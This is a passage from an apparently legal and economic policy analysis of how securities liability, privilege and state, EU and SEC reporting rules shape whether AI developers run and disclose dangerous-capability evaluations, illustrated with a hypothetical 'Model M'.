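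The developer in the earlier example expects $200 million of liability if it tests. If it would also expect $120 million of liability for making a safety claim without testing, then testing adds only $80 million. The right side of the condition falls from $250 million to $130 million, so the developer tests.

But the developer could also drop the claim. Suppose customers and investors care a little about the missing statement, and silence costs the developer $30 million. When the developer compares testing with silence, the right side of the comparison is $220 million, so it neither tests nor makes the claim. It would prefer to test only if silence cost more than $50 million. Raising the penalty for untested claims from $120 million to $1 billion would not change this decision, because the developer would stay silent either way.

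Liability for untested claims therefore works best on a developer that would be badly hurt by saying nothing. Anthropic presents safety as part of what its investors are buying, so silence about biological risks would probably hurt it badly. SpaceX sells its AI on other grounds, and before it listed, it gave investors very little information about testing.

Very high penalties could also stop a developer from making a useful claim it is fairly sure of. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) describes a model by Corts (2014) in which companies make "speculative claims" about quality that sometimes turn out to be false. When certainty is expensive, society is better off with some of these claims than with none, so the best penalty is limited. For example, a developer's statement that it thinks its filters would stop most amateurs might be useful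 even if the developer can't prove it.

Liability for hiding bad results can also weaken a developer's incentive to test. If investors think a developer would be caught and punished for concealing a failed test, they will find its silence more reassuring, so the developer gains less by proving that its model passed. Dahm and colleagues found that stricter enforcement reduces concealment but also reduces testing, including tests the company would have reported honestly. They conclude that the best policy may tolerate some concealment. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, also found that the risk of being sued for withholding bad news leads companies to disclose less good news, although they think stricter law can still inform investors efficiently.

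### When testing is compulsory but thoroughness is not

A law could simply require developers to test. They would then choose how hard to look, and the condition applies to that choice instead.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A basic test costs $10 million and detects the ability, if present, 32% of the time. A thorough test with strong elicitation costs $50 million and detects it 80% of the time. As before, each finding saves the developer $1 billion. Liability per dangerous finding is $300 million in the low case and $1 billion in the high case.

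| | Basic test | Thorough test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a dangerous finding | 8% | 20% |
| Value of harm avoided | $80 million | $200 million |
| Net gain with low liability | $46 million | $90 million |
| Net gain with high liability | –$10 million | –$50 million |

With low liability, the developer chooses the thorough test without being told to. With high liability, it would prefer not to test, and if the law requires a test, it runs the basic one because that loses the least money.

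A developer could publish the sentence "we found no dangerous ability" after either test, but investors would learn much less from it if the developer had run only the basic one. The chance that the model has the ability anyway is about 18% after a clean basic test, compared with about 6% after a clean thorough test.

Regulators have trouble closing this gap because they must define a good test in advance. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for toxic smoke. An AI rule that required "a biology evaluation" would specify far less than either of these.

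*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who can choose their own test and finds that they are likely to settle on simple pass/fail certificates. A developer that reports only "below our threshold" is issuing such a certificate, and readers can't tell a comfortable pass from a result of 69.8%. In the same model, a higher standard for certification could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

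#### Publishing every run

Another possible rule would make developers publish every evaluation run, as drug companies increasingly have to register and report every trial. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows when this would backfire. In its model, a company and a regulator both want an unsafe product withdrawn, but the regulator has a higher safety standard. Tests are free, and the company can stop testing at any time before a deadline.

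Suppose the product looks safe enough for now. If test results are public, the company may stop testing early, because one more inconclusive result could lead the regulator to require a withdrawal that the company thinks unnecessary. If the company can test in private, it keeps testing and hides mild warnings, but withdraws the product if a test shows that it is unsafe. The regulator can therefore be better off with private testing when its standard for withdrawal is far from the company's. When the standards are close, the company tests just as much in public, and the regulator is better off seeing every result.

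So a rule requiring developers to publish every run should work well on a developer whose own threshold is close to the government's. It would be riskier with a careless developer, even though that is the kind most people would want the rule for. The result also depends on the company withdrawing a product that it privately knows is unsafe. If it would sell the model anyway, the public gains nothing from the secrecy.

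### How developers could respond in practice

Few developers will stop testing altogether, since they need capability tests to improve their products and often can't separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones. A model that finds flaws in a customer's software can also find them for an attacker. Liability is more likely to affect the optional parts of a test, such as Model M's second run.

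| Decision | A developer that wants to know less | A developer that wants claims it can defend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | Stops after standard prompting | Fixes the tools, budget and scoring rules before the first run |
| Written conclusions | Records the score and discusses its meaning by phone | Records its judgment, the reasons and any dissent |
| Outside review | Has its lawyers hire the tester and keep the report privileged | Hires a reviewer who can publish |
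| Timing | Puts off the strong run until after a share sale | Finishes it before setting the price |
| Filings | Relies on boilerplate warnings | Sends every result near a threshold to the people who write the filings |

Much of the middle column is legal. No securities rule sets a minimum amount of elicitation, and a registration statement can't omit a result that doesn't exist on its effective date. But a developer's reasons for a testing decision can expose it to liability. If the head of testing wrote, "Let's do the strong run after the IPO, when it can't hurt us", investors would have good evidence that the company avoided learning a fact it expected to find, which courts can treat as recklessness.

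A single developer may also do things from both columns. For example, it could commit in advance to a weak protocol, follow it perfectly and record every objection that it was too weak.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety test results "may deter some developers from conducting rigorous safety tests". They do not measure this risk. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would have less to disclose without such a duty, but the economic models independently support the warning.

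Testing can create legal risks beyond liability to investors. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that confirming a dangerous ability can itself be a crime, for example if a tester makes a controlled substance to check that the model's recipe works. Many of the experts they interviewed also thought that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues expect vague definitions to lead some companies to report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, and others to report too little, because they couldn't be sure that legal protections covered a particular report.

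### Testing under legal privilege

A company can withhold privileged documents in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product rule gives weaker protection to material prepared because litigation is expected. A developer might therefore have a law firm commission the second run on Model M and receive the report.

Sending the report to a lawyer would protect the developer less than it might hope. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Model M's 74% score is an underlying fact, so an executive asked under oath about the highest score would generally have to give it. Privilege also doesn't change what a prospectus must contain, but it makes an omission harder for investors to discover, which could tempt a developer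 to risk leaving the result out.

In the Ninth Circuit, a document with both a legal and a business purpose is privileged only if its primary purpose is legal. A developer that runs the same biology test before every release would struggle to show this. It might have a stronger claim to privilege for a special investigation begun after someone had threatened to sue.

Courts have dealt with similar arguments over data breaches. Capital One had a standing contract with the security firm Mandiant when it discovered a large breach in 2019. Capital One's law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. Capital One then shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the company to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because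 Capital One would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuit.

Target ran two investigations of its own data breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court protected most of the lawyers' investigation from disclosure. A developer could copy this arrangement, but investors could still obtain the record of the ordinary investigation.

Privilege also conflicts with most of the right-hand column in the table above. Showing a lawyer's report to METR or a government institute could waive the attorney-client privilege. Citing the report's favorable conclusion in a prospectus could force the developer to hand over the rest, because courts don't let a party rely on part of a privileged report and withhold the unfavorable parts. Underwriters also can't rely on the report for due diligence without seeing it.

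#### What lawyers did to cybersecurity reports

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) provides the best evidence of how privilege changes technical work. It draws on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. After a breach, lawyers often direct the investigation so they can claim privilege over it. The interviewees described lawyers who told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited the investigators' direct contact with the client's staff, and restricted who could read the investigators' conclusions. Some lawyers asked for no written report.

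*Lessons Lost* (2023), a related study by Woods, Wolff and other colleagues, drew on 69 interviews and found that lawyers' contractual and communication requirements could slow the response to an attack. Companies, and the insurers that cover many of them, also lost information that could have helped prevent the next attack.

Interviews can't measure how often this happens or how many extra breaches it causes. But the interviewees came from different sides of the business, and the lawyers had little reason to invent a story that made them look bad.

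These investigations still took place, because a hacked company has to find out how the attacker got in. Liability mostly affected what people wrote down and who could learn from it. The same could happen to an AI evaluation that the developer needs for its own release decision. If the testing team finds that Model M can plan an experiment it was supposed to refuse, but tells a lawyer by phone and never sends the engineers a list of the prompts that worked, the developer loses much of the test's value.

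### Evidence on whether companies test

Companies that audit their own factories for pollution face a problem much like that of Model M's developer, because an audit may find violations that regulators or neighbors can use against them. Oregon passed the first law making such audits privileged in 1993, and more than twenty states later adopted a privilege, immunity from some penalties, or both. Supporters argued that companies would audit more if the results couldn't hurt them.

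The evidence for that is weak. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed facilities in 1998 and found little sign that those in states with such laws audited more. Many companies had other reasons to audit, such as finding a problem before an inspector did. The survey can't rule out a small effect, and the states that passed these laws may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. They found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures, and also if they received immunity for what they reported. But Short and Toffel counted reports, and a facility could report more violations without auditing any more carefully.

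Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied audits directly, using data from Michigan manufacturers, and found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit. Bar-Gill and Porat would predict this if those facilities suspected what an audit would find, though badly run facilities may also neglect audits along with everything else. The study found no significant long-term improvement in compliance among the facilities that did audit. A capability test, like an audit, has little value if nobody acts on the results.

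Doctors face the opposite incentive, since a patient can sue them for failing to order a test. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients can't sue for negligent care but family members treated there can. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra care that doctors provide when they can be sued is testing.

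The comparison with doctors is useful mainly because it shows that liability encourages testing when it covers the failure to test. A doctor who misses a tumor can be liable for not looking, but a developer is generally not liable to investors just because it never tested Model M for biology. Liability to victims would be closer to the doctor's, but that is a matter for tort law.

None of these studies examined AI evaluations, and the environmental ones examined regulatory penalties more than investor suits. Still, the studies cast doubt on whether a privilege or immunity alone would produce many more tests. They also give some support to the worry about developers that already expect bad news.

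### Evidence on what companies report

Researchers know much more about how liability affects reporting than about how it affects testing, because they can count what companies publish. Their results seem to conflict partly because the studies looked at different lawsuits and different kinds of news.

| Study | What it compared | What it found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) | Companies before and after 827 class actions over disclosure, filed from 1996 to 2005 | They gave investors less information afterward |
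| Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) | Companies before and after states made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on the company's behalf | They issued more forecasts and voluntary 8-Ks, and their 10-K discussions got longer |
| Houston and others (2019) | Companies affected and unaffected by three legal changes that raised or lowered the risk of investor suits | Higher risk led to more earnings forecasts and lower risk to fewer, mainly forecasts of bad news |

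The first two studies suggest that lawsuits make companies say less. Companies that investors sue may differ from others, though, because a suit often follows a collapse in the share price, and a company in trouble may have less to forecast. Bourveau and colleagues avoid much of this problem because the states changed their laws at different times, for reasons that had little to do with any one company's disclosures. But they studied derivative suits, which accuse managers of breaching their duties to the company, and damages in these suits usually go to the company rather than to investors.

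Houston and colleagues studied a risk closer to a Rule 10b-5 suit over Model M and found the opposite effect, probably because a company can limit its damages by releasing bad news early, before more people buy at an inflated price. Skinner (1994) had found a similar pattern in a small sample of companies, which warned investors in advance of about a quarter of their large negative earnings surprises but of less than a tenth of their other results.

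A developer has less reason to warn early about a capability score than an executive has to warn early about bad earnings. Bad earnings will come out anyway when the quarter ends, so the executive chooses only whether to announce them a few weeks sooner. Model M's 74% score has no scheduled disclosure date. If the developer thinks the score may stay secret for years, the threat of a suit is a weaker incentive to disclose it, and may encourage the developer to keep it secret.

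#### Boilerplate

Litigation risk can also change how companies write. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the risk factors in annual reports before and after the SEC required them in 2005. While they were voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued described more risks, revised the text more from year to year and wrote more readably. After the SEC's rule, the other companies mostly caught up. This is the best evidence that liability can improve a disclosure, but it comes from a period when the safe harbor protected companies that gave good warnings.

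Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticize risk factors that were longer and more boilerplate. Careful companies may write more, so the study doesn't prove that padding protects a company from criticism. A lawyer advising a developer could still reasonably conclude that a long generic section is safer than a short specific one, even if the SEC's leaders object to excessive length.

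AI disclosures show signs of the same habit. In the study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 26% of companies mentioned AI in the risk factors of their latest 10-Ks but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Companies that mention a risk from a technology they don't otherwise discuss may be protecting themselves, or may worry about what competitors and criminals will do with it. Across all companies, filings averaged 2.7 sentences on AI risk, which leaves little room for detail. The study also reviews earlier research on cybersecurity, which found that companies disclosed more after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures got better.

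Changes in what developers report can easily be mistaken for changes in how they test. If Anthropic's next system card had fewer biology scores than the last one, the company might have run fewer tests, or it might have run the same tests and published fewer results on its lawyers' advice. A longer card wouldn't prove the testing had improved, either.

No published study appears to have measured whether an AI developer tested less or tested better after it became subject to SEC reporting. A researcher could compare how Anthropic's testing changed after November 2026 with how testing changed at OpenAI, which is still private. The comparison would be rough because there are so few developers and new models come out every few months. The researcher would also need the developers' internal logs to see how many evaluation runs they started, how much elicitation they used and which results they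 never made public. Investors can't get this information from the system cards, though METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see some of it.

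## How a reporting rule could protect testing

California already requires the largest developers to publish safety test results, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has its own version. An SEC rule on evaluation results would add to these duties. It would have to get results published without giving developers a reason to stop testing.

### The duties that already exist

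The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that train very large models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Before or when they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a weapon.

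The summary has to cover assessments made under the developer's own published safety framework. If Model M's second run was part of that framework, the summary has to include the 74% result. If the run was a tester's side experiment, the developer could argue that the law doesn't cover it. The state can also penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

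California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover an unnoticed grading error, but it would not cover hiding the 74%. It was a late compromise. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists it among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

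Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's RAISE Act into line with California's law and gave New York's financial regulator rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's ban on false statements and its good-faith exemption mostly word for word, but gives developers less time to report incidents.

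The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish a summary where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. They must also update the report if new evidence, such as a better elicitation method, undermines its conclusions, a duty that has no clear equivalent in US securities law.

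| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The AI Office in detail; the public sometimes, in summary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Good-faith defense for false statements | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | None as such, but fines require intent or negligence |
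| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force; the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |

For a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum EU penalty is about $2 billion. California's maximum of $1 million is about eight minutes of that developer's revenue and would hardly affect a decision about whether to run a test.

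Congress could replace the state laws. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports. In an announcement carried by Capitol Releases, its sponsors promise a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would go further, with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block models and an override of state AI laws. No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and Congress does not appear to have passed one since.

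### When a state report contradicts a 10-K

Suppose Model M's developer publishes the 74% in its California report and only the 62% in its 10-K. Investors can't sue under California's or New York's AI law, and neither law counts a fall in the share price as damage to property. But both laws leave other legal duties intact, so investors can sue under Rule 10b-5 and use the state report as evidence.

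The report would help plaintiffs most at the start of the case, before they can demand internal documents, because it is the company's own dated statement that a higher score existed. Pao and colleagues note that in the Cruise case, the gaps between the regulatory record and the company's public account were enough to support allegations of falsity and scienter.

Large developers must regularly send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and New York will require the same. Both states exempt these summaries from their public-records laws, but the exemption alone doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy once a case is under way. New York's regulator may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, which could include the SEC.

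The state laws can also make executives aware of safety concerns. California requires large developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and to share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Pao and colleagues describe a similar requirement in a new Connecticut law. If the concerns shared in January included the head of testing's objection about Model M, the chief executive would struggle to claim ignorance of it when the company made a filing in February.

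Two documents can differ for innocent reasons. They may describe different versions of the model, or the company may have got the 74% result after filing the 10-K. "Catastrophic" and "material" also mean different things, so a model that poses no catastrophic risk under California's definition could still need a safeguard that delays its release and costs investors $500 million.

The two laws also allow different defenses. If a grading error puts a wrong score in both the California report and a registration statement, California may excuse it as an honest mistake, but the company has no such excuse under Section 11. A cautious lawyer will therefore keep the score out of the registration statement. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a technical definition. That advice is sound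 for a client, but following it would leave investors with less to check.

### Furnishing results instead of filing them

The SEC could create an 8-K item for evaluation results and treat the information as furnished. Section 18 would then not cover mistakes in it, and Section 11 would cover them only if the developer chose to include the report in a registration statement. Companies already furnish their quarterly earnings announcements, which often move share prices more than anything else they publish.

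Rule 10b-5 would still cover a developer that knowingly reported 62% as its best result. Most of the liability for honest errors would disappear, and that is the liability most likely to make a developer regret running a test. But investors would lose their easiest claim.

Furnishing doesn't help in an initial public offering, because everything in an S-1 is filed. The SEC would need to create a separate exemption, for example by letting the developer attach its evaluation report as an exhibit that doesn't count as part of the registration statement for Section 11. The SEC has general power to grant exemptions that serve the public interest and protect investors, though someone would probably challenge this one in court.

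### Describing the process or reporting the scores

Since 2023, Item 106 of Regulation S-K has required companies to describe in their 10-Ks how they assess and manage cybersecurity risks. They must say whether they use outside assessors, which managers are responsible, and how the board oversees the work. They don't have to publish the results of security tests.

A version for AI could require a developer to describe how it chooses its tests, how much elicitation it uses, who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and how results reach the board. Such a rule would not penalize a developer for a bad score, so it would discourage testing very little. It might encourage some testing, since a developer that does almost none would have to disclose that or mislead investors. The remaining danger, as the *SolarWinds* ruling shows, is describing a process that staff know the company doesn't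 follow.

But investors would not learn about the 74%, and process descriptions easily turn into boilerplate. For example, "We use a range of elicitation methods" describes both of Model M's runs. The SEC could reduce boilerplate by asking for quantities that don't reveal the result, such as the number of runs, the computing budget, the hours of expert time and the share of models that an outside evaluator tested.

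The SEC is moving away from rules like this. A list of possible cuts to company disclosures, published on Mondaq, includes simplifying Item 106 to avoid "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". For AI testing, getting companies to change their practices would be the main benefit of a reporting rule.

A broader change to disclosure rules could weaken any rule on reporting scores. *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (Atkins, 2026) mentions that a few commenters suggested a "materiality overlay", which would let companies omit anything Regulation S-K requires if it isn't material. The developer could then decide that the 74% result was immaterial and leave it out, and readers would not know whether it had done so or had no such result.

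### A fixed format

In 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it report what threat a test is meant to measure, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they used, how they elicited its abilities, how the model scored, how humans did on the same test, and how the results led to the developer's conclusion. It comes with a three-page template.

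Much of the half-truth problem arises because developers don't know which test conditions a reader needs. A template specifies many of them in advance. If Model M's developer had to fill in a line for elicitation, a specialist who saw "standard prompting, no tools" beside the 62% would know that the score might understate the model's capability. A court could also measure the report against the template, much as the engineering definition of Level 4 helped the court in the Cruise case.

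Every line in the form is also a factual claim that could be wrong, so a detailed form without legal protection might frighten developers more than a vague paragraph does. And a developer can fill in the form perfectly for a poor test. To catch the second run, the form would need to list every run on the task, including those the developer thinks don't count. STREAM focuses on individual evaluations, so it doesn't guarantee such a list.

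STREAM also began with benchmarks, which are tests that produce a score. Anthropic based its judgment that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 mainly on experts' assessments of their work with the model, which are harder to fit into a template. Cyber tests would need a separate template.

### A safe harbor for good-faith results

The 1995 safe harbor covers forecasts but not test results. The SEC's climate rules contain two ideas for protecting test results as well, though companies never got to use either.

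The first protection was in the SEC's 2022 climate disclosure proposal, which would have required companies to estimate the emissions of their suppliers and customers. Companies can't measure these emissions directly, so the SEC proposed that an estimate would not count as fraudulent unless someone showed that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or had not disclosed it in good faith. A capability score resembles such an estimate because it also describes the present and depends heavily on the method used to produce it.

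The SEC dropped those emissions, and the protection for them, from the final rule in March 2024. The final rule's narrower safe harbor extended the 1995 protection to companies' climate targets, plans for moving to a low-carbon economy, scenario analyses and internal carbon prices, but excluded historical facts. The same safe harbor for AI would protect the statement "we plan to add filters before release" but not the 62% figure.

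The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. The SEC paused it in April 2024 while a federal appeals court considered nine lawsuits, and in May 2026 the agency proposed rescinding the rule as "a dramatic overreach of the Commission's statutory authority", according to Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule* (2026). Opponents of a rule on AI evaluations would cite that statement against the SEC. They would have a weaker case against a voluntary safe harbor, because it would not require anyone to disclose anything.

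A good-faith safe harbor could lead a developer to run a test it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, a $50 million test would save the developer $200 million but add $200 million of expected liability, so it was not worth running. If the safe harbor halved that liability, the total cost would be $150 million, less than the $200 million it would save, and the developer would run the test.

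The protection would need conditions, or it would shelter careless work. It could apply only if the developer:

- wrote down its method and scoring rules before the first run
- reported every run on the task, including the highest
- kept the logs
- corrected errors promptly after finding them

Under these conditions, a company would lose the protection if it reported only the 62%, but would keep it if it reported both runs, even if management turned out to be wrong about whether the tools had supplied the answers. The safe harbor should not cover untested safety claims, because the risk of being sued over them is one of the few incentives to test that securities law gives developers.

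### Protection for outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR would be more willing to let a prospectus quote it if that didn't expose it to a share of a multibillion-dollar claim. Accountants already have this kind of exemption when they review a company's quarterly figures, which involves much less work than a full audit. Rule 436(c) keeps their review report from making them liable as experts under Section 11. The 2024 climate rule would have done the same for firms that gave limited assurance on emissions figures. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) lists the expert-consent provisions among those the SEC now wants to remove.

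An exemption for evaluators would leave Rule 10b-5 in place, so an evaluator that lied could still be liable. Directors and underwriters would not get the easier defense of relying on an expert, so they would have to look into the finding themselves. That seems a good trade when the evaluator could never have paid much of a judgment anyway.

Credit-rating agencies had such an exemption before the financial crisis, but they had a conflict of interest because issuers chose and paid them. An exemption for AI evaluators could therefore exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, require disclosure of fees, and apply only when the developer can't block publication. It could also cover only measurements, so that an evaluator would be protected for reporting 74% but not for vouching that Model M is safe.

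Signatories to the EU code agree not to sue independent evaluators over their testing or published findings, provided the evaluators respect limits such as not misusing personal data or endangering public safety. This commitment would not prevent lawsuits from investors.

### Delay and redaction

The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule also added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. A company that suffers a cyber incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material and, if it is, must file a report within four business days of deciding. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response to the incident.

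A company can postpone the whole report only if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the attorney general can extend it by another 30, then by a final 60 in extraordinary national security cases. AT&T, an early user of the delay, learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July.

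Few evaluation results would need a delay. A score of 74% doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but the prompts used to get it might, so the developer could publish the score and withhold the prompts. California and New York already let a developer redact its safety report to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Five years is also the outer limit for filing a Rule 10b-5 suit, so in most cases a court could still see what the developer had removed.

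A delay makes more sense if a model has found a flaw in software that hospitals or banks use, since even a short announcement could send attackers looking for it. The developer should not sell shares in the meantime, and its insiders could not trade.

Letting the attorney general decide whether a disclosure can be delayed prevents companies from declaring their own bad news a security risk. This works less well when the government is in a dispute with the company, as it was with Anthropic in 2026, because officials could grant or refuse a delay for reasons unrelated to the danger. A panel that included technical staff from a testing institute might be a better judge.

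### Two proposals for the SEC

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to apply its approach to cybersecurity to AI. The SEC would first issue guidance on which AI events and risks are material, then add an AI incident item to Form 8-K and a section to the 10-K on how a company tests, monitors and governs its AI. It would also keep bringing cases over false claims. Strauss and colleagues credit the cybersecurity rule with making reports faster and more comparable.

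Their evidence that investors hear too little comes from 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model to sort the filings with enough text, and counted 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most filings announced deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. That pattern is plausible because companies mostly choose what to report about AI on the form, but nobody knows how many material problems they left out.

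Strauss and colleagues deliberately tie reporting to business effects instead of "abstract" capabilities. Their examples of incidents include an outage, a model that misprices loans and the loss of a supplier's model. Under their plan, Model M's 74% would not trigger an 8-K unless it led to something like a costly delay. Through guidance, they would also ask companies to track some safety measures internally, such as how often users get around a model's safeguards, but only to help decide whether they must report.

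They also want large private companies to report. They would cap certain exempt fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime. They would also count each investor behind a pooled investment vehicle, so that a company with hundreds of backers could not appear to have only a few. Anthropic has since gone public, but these changes would still matter for OpenAI.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee took a more modest approach on 4 December 2025, when it voted to recommend guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report on material uses of AI inside the company and in consumer products. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the committee's complaint about a "lack of consistency" in current disclosures. The committee's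 draft, excerpted in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), would fit the guidance into existing items, including Items 106 and 303.

This would be better suited to a bank or retailer that uses AI than to a company that builds frontier models, since those three disclosures don't call for an evaluation score. Atkins was not persuaded even by this limited proposal. Nelson Mullins quotes his view that investors "can rely on our current principles-based rules" to learn how AI affects companies.

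### The case against using securities law

Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, but the people most at risk from Model M may not own any, and the harm they suffer may never affect the share price.

Suppose Model M creates a 0.1% chance of an attack that would do $200 billion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $200 million. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that anyone would trace the attack to its model, and that it would then lose $5 billion, its own expected loss is:

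0.001 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $2.5 million

That is about 0.015% of revenue for a quarter in which a company takes in $17 billion. A lawyer could still argue that it is material because the worst case is so large, but the calculation leaves out nearly all of the harm that makes the test worth running.

Investors may also welcome evaluation results that alarm other people. If a high score on a cyber capability evaluation raised the share price, nobody would sue over the disclosure, and the developer would face no market penalty for the danger.

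Madison Condon (2020), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, gives a reason to think that some shareholders do care about harm to outsiders. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole economy loses money if one of its companies badly damages the rest. Such a fund might want Model M's results even if the developer would never have to pay for the damage from an attack. But courts have mostly judged materiality by the value of the company whose shares are for sale, so the fund would need a specific disclosure rule to get the results.

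The best evidence for putting safety information in financial reports comes from mines. The Dodd-Frank Act made mining companies that report to the SEC include their safety records in those reports. These records, such as citations from federal inspectors, were already public on a government website. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared those companies' mines with mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Relative to the other mines, citations then fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, but labor productivity also fell by about 0.9%.

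So a safety rule in securities law can help people who own no shares. But a mining company can't avoid a citation by deciding not to look, because the inspector works for the government. An AI developer produces most of its own test results. The mine study therefore supports putting results in filings when someone else decides which tests to run, and tells us much less about a rule that leaves this to the developer. (Even the mine disclosures may move. The list carried by Mondaq includes taking them out of the 10-Q and putting them in a separate filing.)

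Securities law also doesn't cover every AI developer. OpenAI doesn't have to file a 10-K while it stays private, and neither does a foreign developer that sells no securities in the United States. An AI safety law can cover a company based on the model it builds. For these reasons, a dedicated law is the better place for a duty to test, and the SEC may help most by making sure that companies don't face needless liability for publishing the results.

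### Three designs applied to Model M

Suppose Model M's developer is listed and is deciding whether to do the second run before it files its 10-K.

The developer must report its highest score on each dangerous capability test in its 10-K and in any registration statement. It has full securities liability for those scores, with no new protection.

A reporting rule could require a developer to describe in its 10-K how it tests its models, and to report in an 8-K any AI incident with a material effect on the business. Strauss and colleagues propose something close to this.

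An AI law could require developers to run a biology test before release, with a minimum level of effort to elicit the model's capabilities. The developer would report every run in a fixed format and furnish the report on Form 8-K, with dangerous details redacted if needed. A safe harbor would protect the developer and its outside evaluators if they acted in good faith. In an initial public offering, the report would be an exhibit not subject to Section 11 liability.

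| | Scores with full liability | Process and incidents | Protected safety report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the public learns if the second run takes place | The 74% | How the developer tests, but neither score unless a material incident reveals it | Both scores, the tools used and the disagreement about what they mean |
| What the public learns if it doesn't | The 62%, with no sign that the test was weak | Perhaps that the developer uses only standard prompting | The 62%, and that elicitation was below the legal minimum |
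| Liability for an honest grading error | Section 11, if the score is in a registration statement | Little, since there is no score to get wrong | Little, if the developer corrects it promptly |
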